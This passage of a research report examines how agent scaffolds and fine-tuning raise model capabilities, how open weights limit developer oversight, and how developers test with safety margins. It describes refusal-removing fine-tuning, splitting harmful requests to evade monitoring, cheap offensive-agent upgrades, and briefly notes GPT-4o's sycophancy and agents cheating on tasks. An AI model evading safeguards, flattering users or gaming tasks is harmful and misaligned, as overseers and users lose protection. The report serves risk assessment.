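where *V*(model) is the variance in the models' general ability on the test and *V*(fit) is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. A value of 1 means that the scaffolds rank the models identically, and a value near 0 means that the two rankings are almost unrelated.

Agreement ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The fit between model and scaffold varies more than five times as much as the models' general ability at 0.15, and about a sixth as much at 0.85. These estimates could change a good deal with more scaffolds, because the leaderboard has only two or three for each test. The 95 per cent intervals run from 0.00 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard, so the two tests do seem to differ.

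A scaffold can affect scores a lot even when agreement is high. If it raises every model's score equally, the ranking doesn't change, so the formula doesn't capture its effect. CORE-Bench Hard had the highest agreement, yet Gundlach and colleagues found their largest differences between scaffolds on the same test. A developer might correctly predict that its model will lead on such a test and still be far wrong about the score.

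Adding similar tasks to a test barely improves the reliability of its model ranking. Hardy and colleagues calculate that an unlimited number of them would raise reliability on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Running more tasks in the same few scaffolds measures those combinations of model and scaffold more precisely, but provides almost no information about other combinations. The analysis also gives an 84 per cent probability that success on a particular task varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds can therefore get the same total score by solving different tasks, so a safety tester who sees an unchanged average could miss a new success on the one task that matters.

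A scaffold that helps a model on one kind of task can also make it worse on another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model working alone with several cooperating copies of it, keeping the tools, prompts and computation the same, across 260 combinations of model, design and task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, copies working under a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. (These are relative changes, so an 80.8 per cent gain would take a score of 20 to about 36.) On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every cooperative design did worse than a single agent, and copies working independently did 70.0 per cent worse. One reason is that the copies share a fixed amount of computation and use part of it to exchange messages.

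Even the people who maintain a scaffold cannot reliably tell whether a change will improve it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, an open-source coding agent, on the same 50 software repairs with the same model. The releases solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the tasks, with a mean of 30.5 per cent. Later releases tended to score slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.21, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 23 per cent of the time. Token use nearly doubled over the same releases.

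Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that some releases were clearly worse than earlier ones, but every such release they documented had passed all the project's automated tests, which check whether the code works and not how well the agent performs. Changes to the components that connect to the model and manage its context were the most likely to make the agent worse. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks but also used more tokens.

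The study is limited evidence about outsiders in general. With 35 releases, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a slow improvement. Successive releases by one team also resemble each other much more than scaffolds by different teams do, and a very different design might have done far better with the same model.

### Changes after release

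People keep developing new scaffolds after a test ends and rarely forget a useful design, so an unchanged model's best attainable score can only rise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source coding scaffolds averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A developer that took a month to test its model in the most frequently updated one would finish more than 70 releases behind.

As inference gets cheaper, more people can afford expensive designs. If the price of a model call fell tenfold, someone who can now afford 8 calls per problem could run LATS, a tree search that can need 80.

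Automated search also lets the same number of builders try more designs. One run of Meta-Harness tries about 60 scaffolds in a few hours, so the number of builders understates the number of designs tried. The model that runs the search can be newer than the one it improves, as when Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write scaffolds for GPT-3.5. A developer testing a model today cannot include designs that a future model will write. Gains from automated search have sometimes disappeared on new tasks, though, so 60 attempts by a program are probably worth less than 60 attempts by people with different ideas.

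Most builders move on when a better model appears, and they design their next scaffold for that one. As a result, people may never build the scaffold that would suit an older model best, unless someone has a particular reason to keep using that model.

### From honest work to harmful use

Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer can unintentionally increase risk by making a legitimate improvement that also helps someone do harm. In security work, for example, finding a flaw in a program helps both the engineer who repairs it and the criminal who exploits it.

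Many scaffold features are even more general. A scaffold that shortens old tool results and interrupts a model when it repeats itself can help with a long software repair, and the same design could help with a long intrusion. The materials in a scaffold can also help with an intrusion. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that lacks offensive hacking skills but may acquire them when its prompt includes the manual for an attack tool.

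How much of an honest improvement carries over to harmful tasks is mostly unknown, because researchers usually test scaffolds on ordinary work. Pimpale and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In February 2025 they forecast how well agents would do in January 2026, both in a simple scaffold and with the best publicly known methods:

| Test | Simple scaffold | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
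| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |

The gap is 33 points for repairs and 11 for hacking. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap for hacking is smaller because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. If so, the hacking gap should widen as more people try. Another possible explanation is that hacking exercises benefit less from a better scaffold, and these forecasts don't show which is right.

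In early 2025, Williams and colleagues looked for verifiable examples of harm caused by a modified model and found few. They note that it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm, and that news reports of misuse tend to omit whether anyone had altered the model. The shortage of cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Attempts to forecast the gains

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, needed an estimate of how much post-training enhancements would add to a model over time. Other people keep improving a model after it is stolen or published, so an assessment based only on its abilities at release would underestimate the risk. To make the estimate, Eli and Joel extended the data that Davidson and colleagues had collected and looked for a trend in the compute-equivalent gain. They describe their results as very rough and conclude that the existing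 data are insufficient for a good forecast.

A central uncertainty was how well enhancements combine. Four enhancements that are each worth a fivefold increase in training compute would together be worth a 625-fold increase (5⁴) if they work independently, but no more than a fivefold increase if they all correct the same weakness. Eli and Joel therefore called for experiments on combinations, and for testing dangerous abilities directly instead of averaging over many tasks.

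Pimpale and colleagues avoided this problem by extrapolating scores directly. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, then used that rating to predict its test score. On past data, the method's typical error for leading models was about 9.5 points. Their forecast for simple scaffolds now looks too low. They expected a score of 54 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, but *Harness Engineering* cites a score of about 74 per cent for mini-SWE-agent. They had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent advances in using more computation at inference.

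The most encouraging evidence for forecasters concerns fine-tuning. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the scores of about 7,000 models, most of them open-weight models that someone had trained further. They estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below. Their estimate is an S-shaped curve,

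*q*(*C*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*)),

where *C* is the compute and the other letters are constants fitted to each test. They fitted the curve to the models from one period, then checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, mostly of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98. On difficult mathematics, the attainable score kept rising.

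This suggests that thousands of people can work on similar models without raising the attainable score very far. But the result may not apply to scaffolds. The six tests do not require a model to act over many steps, and the periods in the main comparison were mostly three months long. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that a new kind of method could raise the curve. The curve also leaves out the top 2 per cent of models, which matter most to a safety tester. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed effects, a scaffold at the 98th percentile gains about 10 points, while the best of 1,000 gains 16.

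Kim and colleagues tried to predict the performance of scaffolded agents. Their statistical model explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores not used to fit it, but it picked the best design in 87 per cent of new cases. The kind of scaffold that suits a task therefore seems easier to predict than the score it will reach. They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, which may help a developer. However, the statistical model relies partly on measurements of how the agents work together, such as how often they pass on each other's errors. A developer would have to run a scaffold to get these measurements, so could not use the full method on one that nobody has built.

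### The objection that outsiders add little

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued over whether released models have an "overhang" of unused ability. Those who thought the overhang was large said companies move on to the next model before exploring the current one. If they are right, a model might already be past a danger threshold when a test first shows it getting close.

Sceptics answered that skilled people had tried to find this hidden ability and had gained less than they would have by waiting about six months for a better model. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's own training of GPT-4 helped far more than METR's scaffolds did, which fits that view. The sceptics also argued that reinforcement learning now brings out much of what clever scaffolds used to. They asked for examples of useful tasks that current models fail at but could do with a better scaffold. Their opponents replied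 that nobody could have listed the later uses of earlier models either, so a lack of examples proves little.

Later evidence on coding mostly favours the sceptics. *Harness Engineering* hypothesises that adding complexity to a scaffold brings diminishing gains. It compares mini-SWE-agent, which scored 74 per cent, with a scaffold that an automated search developed from a similarly simple start, which scored 71.9 per cent. The two figures may come from different models, so they don't show that the search was useless, but they give no sign that better scaffolds could still bring large gains.

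The sceptics' case is weaker outside the tasks on which companies train their models. Some sceptics accepted that models might be capable of more on messy work whose results are hard to check, and a 2026 experiment supports this. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poetry from a limited number of scores. Its results roughly doubled when the researchers told it that high scores were possible and, after each answer it submitted, replaced it with a fresh copy that had a summary of the work so far. Another scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget, which mostly led the agent to waste the budget. Both scaffolds aimed to keep the agent working, and it would have been hard to say in advance which would succeed.

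The comparison with the next model also leaves out part of the safety problem. The next model may well bring a larger gain in six months than any scaffold, but the developer can test it before release. The current model is already out, and the developer may never test it in the scaffold that improves it. Even a modest gain matters if the model was just below a danger threshold. Still, if scaffolds usually add less than a new generation of models does, as the sceptics argue, the developer can use the next model's abilities as a rough guide to how much outsiders could improve the current one.

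### Which gain is unpredictable

The average gain from a new scaffold is fairly predictable. A typical one adds little over a competent existing scaffold, and many make the model perform worse. The Qwen Code releases and METR's comparisons both fit this pattern, so a developer can estimate what most customers will get from its model.

A developer can predict the largest gain from third-party scaffolds only where many people have already worked on similar tasks, as in ordinary coding. On unfamiliar tasks it has little basis for predicting that gain, because a very large gain usually means that the developer's own scaffold lacked something, and a developer that knew what was missing would have added it.

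Developers have the most difficulty predicting where the largest gain will occur, because it depends on the particular combination of model, scaffold and task, and results from other combinations are often a poor guide. A developer can predict its model's average score in other people's scaffolds almost correctly and still not know which ability one of them will improve the most.

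## What changes when the model's weights are public

A developer that cannot predict which scaffold will make its model dangerous may still be able to act once someone has built it, depending on where the model runs. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found "open-source AI agents" behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That phrase could mean a public scaffold, a public model or both. The model's developer could have noticed the requests and closed the account if the model ran on its own servers, but not if the attackers ran a downloaded copy.

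### Four combinations of open and closed

A scaffold is public if anyone can get its code, and a model is public if anyone can download its weights. Either can be public without the other, which gives four combinations:

| Scaffold | Model | Example | Who, besides the user, sees the requests | Who can change the system | Who, besides the user, can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Hosted | Claude Code with Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
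| Public | Hosted | DeepSeek Harness with Claude | Anthropic | The user (scaffold) and Anthropic (model) | Anthropic |
| Private | Public | Perplexity Deep Research, 2025 | Perplexity | Perplexity | Perplexity |
| Public | Public | Mingbird with Gemma 4 on a laptop | Nobody | The user | Nobody |

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) infers from public statements that Perplexity's product was DeepSeek R1 with web browsing added by scaffolding or fine-tuning. If so, Perplexity could see and stop its customers' use of the product, but DeepSeek could not. An individual can also download a model and write a private scaffold for it without anyone else knowing that the system exists.

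Even the last row has a small exception. Wang and Huang explain that Mingbird can connect to an outside search service if the user sets one up. That service would receive the search queries but not the rest of the work.

In this table, control over a run depends more on the model than on the scaffold. If the model is hosted, its developer can end the run regardless of who wrote the scaffold. The owner of a private scaffold controls only the copies that the owner runs.

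Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting service. Most of the measured use of DeepSeek Harness goes through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek can block an account there, but the user can then switch to another host or download the weights. The largest models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of downloaded frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These requirements fall over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

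### One scaffold on two models

A test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, shows the difference. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran several models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI ran the test in Inspect, a public framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

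With Claude Opus 4.8, the framework sent its requests to a cloud service. The public version of Opus 4.8 has safeguards outside the model that can block dangerous requests. To measure the model's full ability, CAISI used a non-public version with those safeguards switched off. A customer who tried the same work on the public version could have been refused or lost their account.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from Hugging Face and loaded them onto its own servers. It chose the settings itself and sent no requests to Z.ai, so Z.ai could not see the test or stop it. In a separate check on ten of the tasks, the model never refused. CAISI notes that users who run their own copy can get around safeguards such as refusals.

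GLM-5.2 offered this freedom but was less capable. It scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The gap has since narrowed, and CAISI later scored a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, at 32 per cent, apparently on the same test.

Open-weight models' lower running costs make up for some of the difference. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at each developer's advertised prices. About 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one run of Opus. But extra attempts don't help with a step the model can never do. V4-Pro didn't get as far through AISI's simulated attack on a company network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier.

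### Seeing, withdrawing and repairing

The developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can do these things centrally for a downloaded model. However, Tse and colleagues note that even a hosted model's developer can see only part of what people finally do with it. A scaffold can hide more by splitting a job into many small requests that look harmless on their own.

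The developer of an open-weight model has only indirect evidence of how people use and modify it. It can study misuse of similar hosted models, look at modified copies posted publicly, or build in a watermark or fingerprint so that others can trace the model's output or models derived from it. Tse and colleagues caution that these marks are harder to maintain once the weights are public. The developer may also never learn of private copies.

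The difference is larger when a developer wants to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues report that this model is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working and people could go on sharing them.

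Flaws are also harder to fix when a model's weights are public. A company that hosts a model can install a fix once, and every scaffold that calls the model gets it, including scaffolds the company doesn't know about. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. A flaw in a base model shared by many products can persist in those whose makers don't update.

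Permanence also benefits honest users. AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers cannot change or retire. Once a developer stops serving an old hosted model, nobody can attach a new scaffold to it, whereas a downloaded model can still be used with scaffolds written later.

Some developers delay publishing a model's weights, a step they can't reverse. Z.ai cited the risk of misuse when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While the model was only hosted, Z.ai could still have changed its plans in response to what people built.

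### Adding fine-tuning to the scaffold

A user of a hosted model can fine-tune it only through the developer's service, as METR did with GPT-4, and only by the methods the service allows. Even so, customers have used such services to override a model's safeguards. A scaffold builder who downloads the weights can train the model in any way, including training it inside a scaffold, as laboratories do with their own models.

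Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. A scaffold is little use for a harmful task if the model refuses the first step. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Once one skilled team has done this and published the altered weights, people who don't know how to train models can run them in a public scaffold. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

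Further training can add ability as well as willingness. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai had far more computing power and expertise than most outsiders, so its gains are closer to an upper limit for outsiders than to a typical result.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is among the most durable protections known for open-weight models, because fine-tuning cannot reactivate what a model never learned. Scaffolds weaken this protection too, because the model can use the missing material if a scaffold finds it on the web or in a folder of documents and puts it in the context. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one of several layers of defence.

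### What a small budget can buy

In Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, an imagined attacker improves a hacking agent without help from a stronger model or outside knowledge. The attacker has five freedoms:

1. Run the agent on a task many times.
2. Allow more steps in each run.
3. After a failure, have the model write advice for its next attempt.
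4. Fine-tune the model on records of its own successes.
5. Have the model redesign the scaffold, using the method that Hu and colleagues developed.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on security exercises written for high-school students. Wei and colleagues used 54 exercises to improve the agent and 36 others to test it. The budget was eight hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, at a cost of under $36.

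The original agent solved 58 per cent of the test exercises in a single attempt. With the budget spent on the best of the five methods, success rose to above 81 per cent, a relative increase of more than 40 per cent. This compares one attempt with many, so it does not mean that each attempt became 40 per cent more likely to succeed.

Most of the gain came from repetition. Over ten attempts, the agent failed an average of 7.3 of the 36 exercises when it simply started again each time and 6.7 when it wrote itself advice, for success rates of about 80 and 81 per cent. The agent kept failing the same exercises. Ten independent attempts, each with a 58 per cent chance of success, would have solved nearly all 36 (1 − 0.42¹⁰ ≈ 99.98 per cent).

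Fine-tuning on only 33 successful runs also helped on new exercises, but longer training made the model's attempts less varied, so making many attempts helped less. Automated redesign found better scaffolds too, though results varied widely between rounds. Both methods used much of the budget before the agent attempted any test exercises.

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can start afresh after a failure, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. A live system may react to the first failed attempt. The exercises were also easy. On two harder sets, with 200 and 40 challenges, the original agent solved about 3 and 7 per cent respectively in one attempt. Current models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment still shows how little it can cost to improve on a single run.

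Only the fourth freedom requires the weights. The other four require only a way to send the model text, so a customer could use them on a hosted model until the developer noticed. When the weights are public, an attacker can combine all five without the risk of the developer noticing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with specialist skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, nearly 28,000 times the budget in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. This attacker could not train such a model from scratch but could do extensive further training. The team trained gpt-oss further with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, concentrating on biology and hacking, and called the process malicious fine-tuning.

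For biology, they trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions and the anti-refusal training. They also tried majority voting, which did not improve the results. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security challenges with a terminal, common security programs and a web browser. They also tried a scaffold, similar to METR's most elaborate 2024 design, in which the model proposes several actions at each step and picks one. None of the additional methods for hacking added more than 4 points.

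The training raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, the company's hosted model, on one test and lower on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It still scored below o3 on hacking, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger threshold in both fields, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

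The fine-tuning in this study was far more thorough than the scaffolding. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic, and that earlier researchers had got better results with designs that track progress and pass subtasks to sub-agents. This limitation matters more because of how the model failed in the hacking tests. It often managed its time badly, made errors in tool calls and gave up on promising approaches. Scaffold builders have since reduced similar faults in other models by interrupting a model when it stalls or rejecting its false claim to have finished. It is therefore unclear how far the test fell short of the worst case.

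Anyone who has gpt-oss can now run it in scaffolds that did not exist when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The consequences are probably limited. Newer open-weight models are much more capable, so someone looking for the most dangerous system would have little reason to start from gpt-oss.

### The case for public weights

Some research is possible only with the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need to read its internal values, which hosted services rarely provide. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research. A hospital or a government can run an open-weight model without sending private data to an outside company, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs.

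Security teams can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case partly supports both views, since a downloaded model did help a defender, but that defender was a company with exceptional expertise in AI.

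Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open-weight model by the risk it adds to what existing tools already make possible. If *R*(*E*) is the expected harm when attackers have the set of tools *E*, the risk that model *M* adds is

*R*(*E* with *M*) − *R*(*E*).

A model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get easily elsewhere. That includes what they can get from hosted models in public scaffolds, since people can attach a scaffold to a model even when its weights are private. Publishing the weights therefore adds risk mainly because the developer can no longer supervise the model's use, restrict fine-tuning or withdraw the release.

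The answer depends heavily on what belongs in *E*. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse biology questions, assuming that attackers could trick the public version or divide a harmful question into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards work well, attackers don't really have such a model, and gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison suggests. An equally capable open-weight model therefore adds more risk as the safeguards on hosted models improve.

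Small additions can also accumulate. Each new model becomes part of *E* for the next one, so ten releases that each raise the expected harm by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even if each release looked acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues give the same warning. The calculation leaves out any improvement in defences over the same period, which could offset some or all of the increase.

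### How far open-weight models are behind

Recent estimates put open-weight models four to eight months behind hosted ones. This lag roughly limits the added risk, because a model that trails the frontier mostly offers abilities that customers of hosted models already have. The eight-month estimate is for DeepSeek V4 Pro and comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The other estimates come directly from the testers.

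| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

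AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its figures show the gap narrowing. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new work. The lag also looks large on long tasks. TechInformed reports that in a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading US models averaged 28.5.

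A scaffold can make up some of this lag. On two tests, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the reminders that Xia and colleagues designed scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did in a generic scaffold. People can usually use a good public scaffold with the hosted model too, so the gap between the two models at their best may not shrink. But an open-weight model in a good scaffold may already do what a hosted model did in the plainer scaffold its developer used for safety tests.

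AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Although the lag limits how new those abilities are, it does not limit how much harm they can do. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

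## What developers do before release: testing with scaffolds and leaving a margin

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it in the best scaffolds it can find, so that the results come closer to what outsiders will achieve with their own. It can also start protections at a capability level below the one it judges dangerous. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin for scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Both steps matter most for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot add protections to copies that people have already downloaded.

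### Testing in several scaffolds

Testers use the term *elicitation* for the effort to get a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed in a test and what it can do with better elicitation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests meant to approximate everything an attacker could get from a model. The tests use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". OpenAI may also fine-tune the model if it plans to publish the weights. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, testers give the agent a scaffold suited to the task and raise the token budget until the model reaches its context limit or stops improving. They then read the transcripts for failures that someone could easily fix. A run that fails because of a badly formatted tool call is poor evidence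 of the model's abilities, and an outsider might correct the fault in an afternoon.

Testing with a single scaffold is risky, even if it is the native one. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on AgencyBench in Anthropic's agent kit than in OpenAI's. METR found the opposite with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a 50 per cent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, but METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A careful tester would therefore run at least the native scaffold, a simple loop and the best public scaffold for the kind of task being tested.

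The tester can then combine the results by taking the best one on each task. Using the scaffold with the best total score is simpler, but taking the best result per task is closer to what an attacker can do, because an attacker with one goal can choose whichever scaffold suits it. METR did something similar across different agents. It credited an imaginary agent with the best result any real agent had achieved on each task, which gave a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR warns that this figure is much too high for any agent with one attempt per task, because it includes lucky runs from all the agents. A tester who combines scaffolds this way can repeat the successful runs to see which ones succeed again.

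Specialists can miss some of a model's ability too, as the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged about its hacking tests of open-weight models. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that others may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. The exception is AI research, where it does not expect any outside group to try much harder than its own staff.

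### How a safety margin works

Anthropic built a margin into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One threshold concerned a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10 per cent of attempts, and considered the threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts on half the tasks and in none on the rest would meet the threshold, with an average success rate of only 5 per cent. A better scaffold might enable such a model to succeed regularly at tasks it had completed only occasionally.

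Testing against a low bar of this kind takes many attempts. If the true success rate on a task is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. It takes 29 attempts to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

The 2023 policy also set a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would fit inside that buffer, but two such enhancements that worked independently would have a combined gain of 25 and would exceed it.

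An invented example shows how the parts combine. Suppose a developer judges that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Call this danger level *d*, the measured score *m* and the allowance for later scaffolds *a*. The developer adds protections if

*m* + *a* ≥ *d*.

The model solves 42 tasks. That score is itself uncertain, with a standard error of √(0.42 × 0.58/100), or about 4.9 points. A cautious developer might use the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval, which is 42 + 1.645 × 4.9 ≈ 50.1. The decision then depends on the allowance:

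| Allowance, in points | Score that triggers protections | Protections if the developer uses 42? | Protections if it uses 50.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | No | No |
| 10 | 50 | No | Yes |
| 15 | 45 | No | Yes |
| 29 | 31 | Yes | Yes |

An allowance of 10 or 15 points covers about the most that a new scaffold usually adds to a competent one on ordinary coding tasks. The 29 points are the gap between a simple scaffold and the best public one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repairs. If the developer uses the raw score, its decision changes at an allowance of 18 points, which is between these figures. A developer that had tested only in a simple scaffold should therefore add protections, while one that had already tried the best public scaffolds might reasonably decide not to.

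Better elicitation lets a developer measure some of the gains that the allowance would otherwise have to estimate. If the developer finds a scaffold that raises the score from 42 to 52, it can reduce the allowance, though probably by less than 10 points, since someone may improve on the new scaffold too.

The allowance also has to cover improvements in scaffolds until the next test. Suppose new public scaffolds raise the attainable score by 2 points a month. A developer that retests every three months needs an allowance of 6 points, and one that retests every six months needs 12. A model that starts at 50.1 would reach 56.1 after three months, which is still below the danger level, and 62.1 after six months, which is above it. For an open-weight model, the allowance has to cover as long as people are likely to use the model.

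### A margin measured in months

METR left a margin for future models in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold, or obtain and defend the resources to operate without human control. To answer that, METR needed an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's next models might be, as well as a score for the current model.

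METR's 95 per cent interval for the current time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times. From each sample, it estimated the model's time horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, then extended the trend. It started each projection from an earlier date, in case OpenAI had used similar models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Doubling the central estimate every four months, the faster of two trends METR had described, would give about 7 hours 38 minutes after six months.

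METR thought that even a horizon of 20 hours would be too short for either danger. To reach 20 hours, a new scaffold would have to multiply the current model's horizon by 7.4 but the worst-case horizon by only 1.5, so most of this margin was for better models. METR thought a different scaffold could help GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but was unlikely to change its conclusions. It had allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.

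METR could not check everything it relied on. It accepted, without verifying, OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR warned that a breakthrough could break the trend. Its tasks may also be too short to measure a 20-hour horizon, since even a hypothetical agent given the best result on every task reached only 15 hours 35 minutes when the faulty tasks were excluded. However, METR has found that agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on its tests, which adds some margin that its figures do not include.

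### What the four companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all test for dangerous abilities, but none of them now publishes a general numerical allowance for later scaffolds. Their main commitments are these:

| Company | Scaffolds in tests | Room for later gains | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No specific rule | No fixed margin | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, or a significantly more capable model |
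| OpenAI | "best presently-available scaffolds" | "appropriate safety margins" | A new or significantly changed deployment, or new elicitation methods "as needed" |
| Google DeepMind | "appropriate scaffolding" | Alert thresholds below the critical level | A version with materially greater ability, or progress that outruns the buffer |
| Meta | "task-optimized agent scaffold" | Tests that aim at an upper limit with current tools | New tools or scaffolds in Meta's own release, or a material change in circumstances |

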